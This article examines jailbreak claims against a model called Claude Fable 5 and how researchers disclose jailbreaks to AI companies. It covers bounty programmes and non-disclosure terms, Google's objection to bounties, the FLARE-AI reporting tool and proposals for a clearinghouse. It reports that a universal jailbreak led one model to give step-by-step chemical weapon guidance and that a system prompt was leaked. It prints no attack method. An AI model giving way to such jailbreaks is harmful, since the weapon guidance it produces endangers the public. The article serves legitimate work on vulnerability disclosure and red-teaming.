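Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that no independent verification of either position was available and that the full technical record was not public. This is the only settled point in the dispute, and it is a reason to distrust both accounts. Pliny and Anthropic could have made verification possible by letting an outside specialist compare the conversations with the logs.

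Nobody can calculate a CJS level from the public record. If Anthropic is right that the cybersecurity answers contained only general public information, they added no capability and the claim was CJS-0. If the same technique would have worked on harder requests, the level could be much higher. 0DIN's formula can't be applied either, because none of its four values is public.

The system prompt that Pliny released would not count under Anthropic's scale even if it was genuine. Anthropic writes that revealing the system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it doesn't intend to prevent this, since it publishes these prompts itself.

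Amazon's claim is much easier to assess than Pliny's, in large part because Amazon's researchers wrote a report, while Pliny posted screenshots. Both Anthropic and an outside expert read the report, the models involved are known, and Anthropic compared the results with those of weaker models. The main open question is how broad the technique was.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak privately often have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases and prompt injection in 71%. Those last two percentages must refer only to policies that take a position on the subject,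 since so few mention AI at all.

Existing reporting channels have little in common. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models would have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

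Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, according to his August article with Gleave. His report included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and knows people at many of the companies, has had better access. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

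### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a second company whose models have the same weakness.

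The companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Attackers can use it as soon as it is public, while the developer needs time to build and test a defence. Organisations with no product to protect take similar care. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* leaves out details of its methods that its writers think would help attackers. A paid, confidential programme also gives researchers an alternative to selling what they find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists further aims, such as assessing the company's safeguards continuously and testing whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

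Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept temporary secrecy but object to making it permanent. In ordinary software security, a researcher usually waits a few months for a fix and can then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

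Companies have some reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak they have blocked, because jailbreaks are harder to declare fixed than most software flaws. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported in GPT-5.6, but the institute still expected to find similar ones. A detailed account of a "resolved" technique could help someone develop the next version. That risk doesn't justify concealing that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took, since secrecy about those facts mainly protects the company's reputation.

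Secrecy also makes it difficult to check how companies grade reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often use unpublished criteria, so a finding that one company treats as critical may hardly interest another. They propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. Both have a stake in this, since one is a researcher who reports jailbreaks and the other heads an organisation that tests models for developers. Their quotations from the agreements are strong evidence of what the terms forbid. Their suggestion that companies may ignore reports because a written record could be used against them in court is more speculative.

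### Google's objection to bounties

Google does not think jailbreaks belong in a disclosure programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on reporting tools inside its products. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI vulnerability programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends content violations elsewhere.

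Google has a point about repairs, because a programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, while a jailbreak exploits tendencies spread throughout a model's training. A bounty paid per example could buy hundreds of variants of one weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 doesn't settle this disagreement, because the company said only how well its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report.

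Even if repairs are slow, Google needs to hear about dangerous jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its tools, they found a thumbs-down button with categories such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither included a place to explain the method or any assurance that someone would act. Google could provide a confidential channel for serious reports without paying for them, so its objection to bounties doesn't justify the lack of such a channel.

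### Anthropic's open cyber programme

Anthropic did roughly this for Fable 5 when the model returned in July. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak through HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though the programme pays nothing. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can also report the same jailbreak to other developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but point out that Anthropic keeps its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks closed. They think the difference reflects outside pressure, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over cybersecurity. That is plausible, but the subjects also differ. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders repair it, while instructions for a weapon give them much less to repair. This is a reason to keep the outputs secret in both programmes, but it doesn't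 explain why a researcher should need permission to say that a biological jailbreak existed and has been fixed.

### A single place to send reports

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws, is meant to save people from filling in a separate form for every company. A reporter answers six required questions, and the tool asks for more detail only when relevant. It then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format for delivery to every affected developer, security agency and incident database. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the tool a demo at its release on 1 July and said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly.

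One of its routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes among software companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if it is serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, as they do for ordinary software flaws.

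Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade every jailbreak by the same criteria, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a company-funded bounty, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Stanford researchers and their colleagues had earlier proposed a similar body, the Disclosure Coordination Center. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that they were discussing a pilot with partners.

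CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models, grade them and authorise public disclosure. Government specialists could test dangerous outputs that a private body might not be allowed to handle. But the National Security Agency also breaks into foreign computers and might want to keep a useful jailbreak for itself. Companies may also be wary of reporting, since a report that reached the government in June led to a model going offline within days. CNAS thinks a standing process would make such reactions less likely, because officials would have a grade based on testing before they chose a response.

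Any clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It could reduce this risk by deleting the prompts sooner than the grades and summaries. The grades and summaries would still be enough to publish comparable figures for each company, which no outsider can now compile.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share jailbreak data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use the agreement. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them.

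The shared jailbreak test from MLCommons reached version 1.0 in October. Companies can use it to measure how much a system's safety falls under attack, and it could replace some of the incompatible tests developers now run. The test applies known techniques to whole systems, so a researcher with a new jailbreak would still need someone to grade it.
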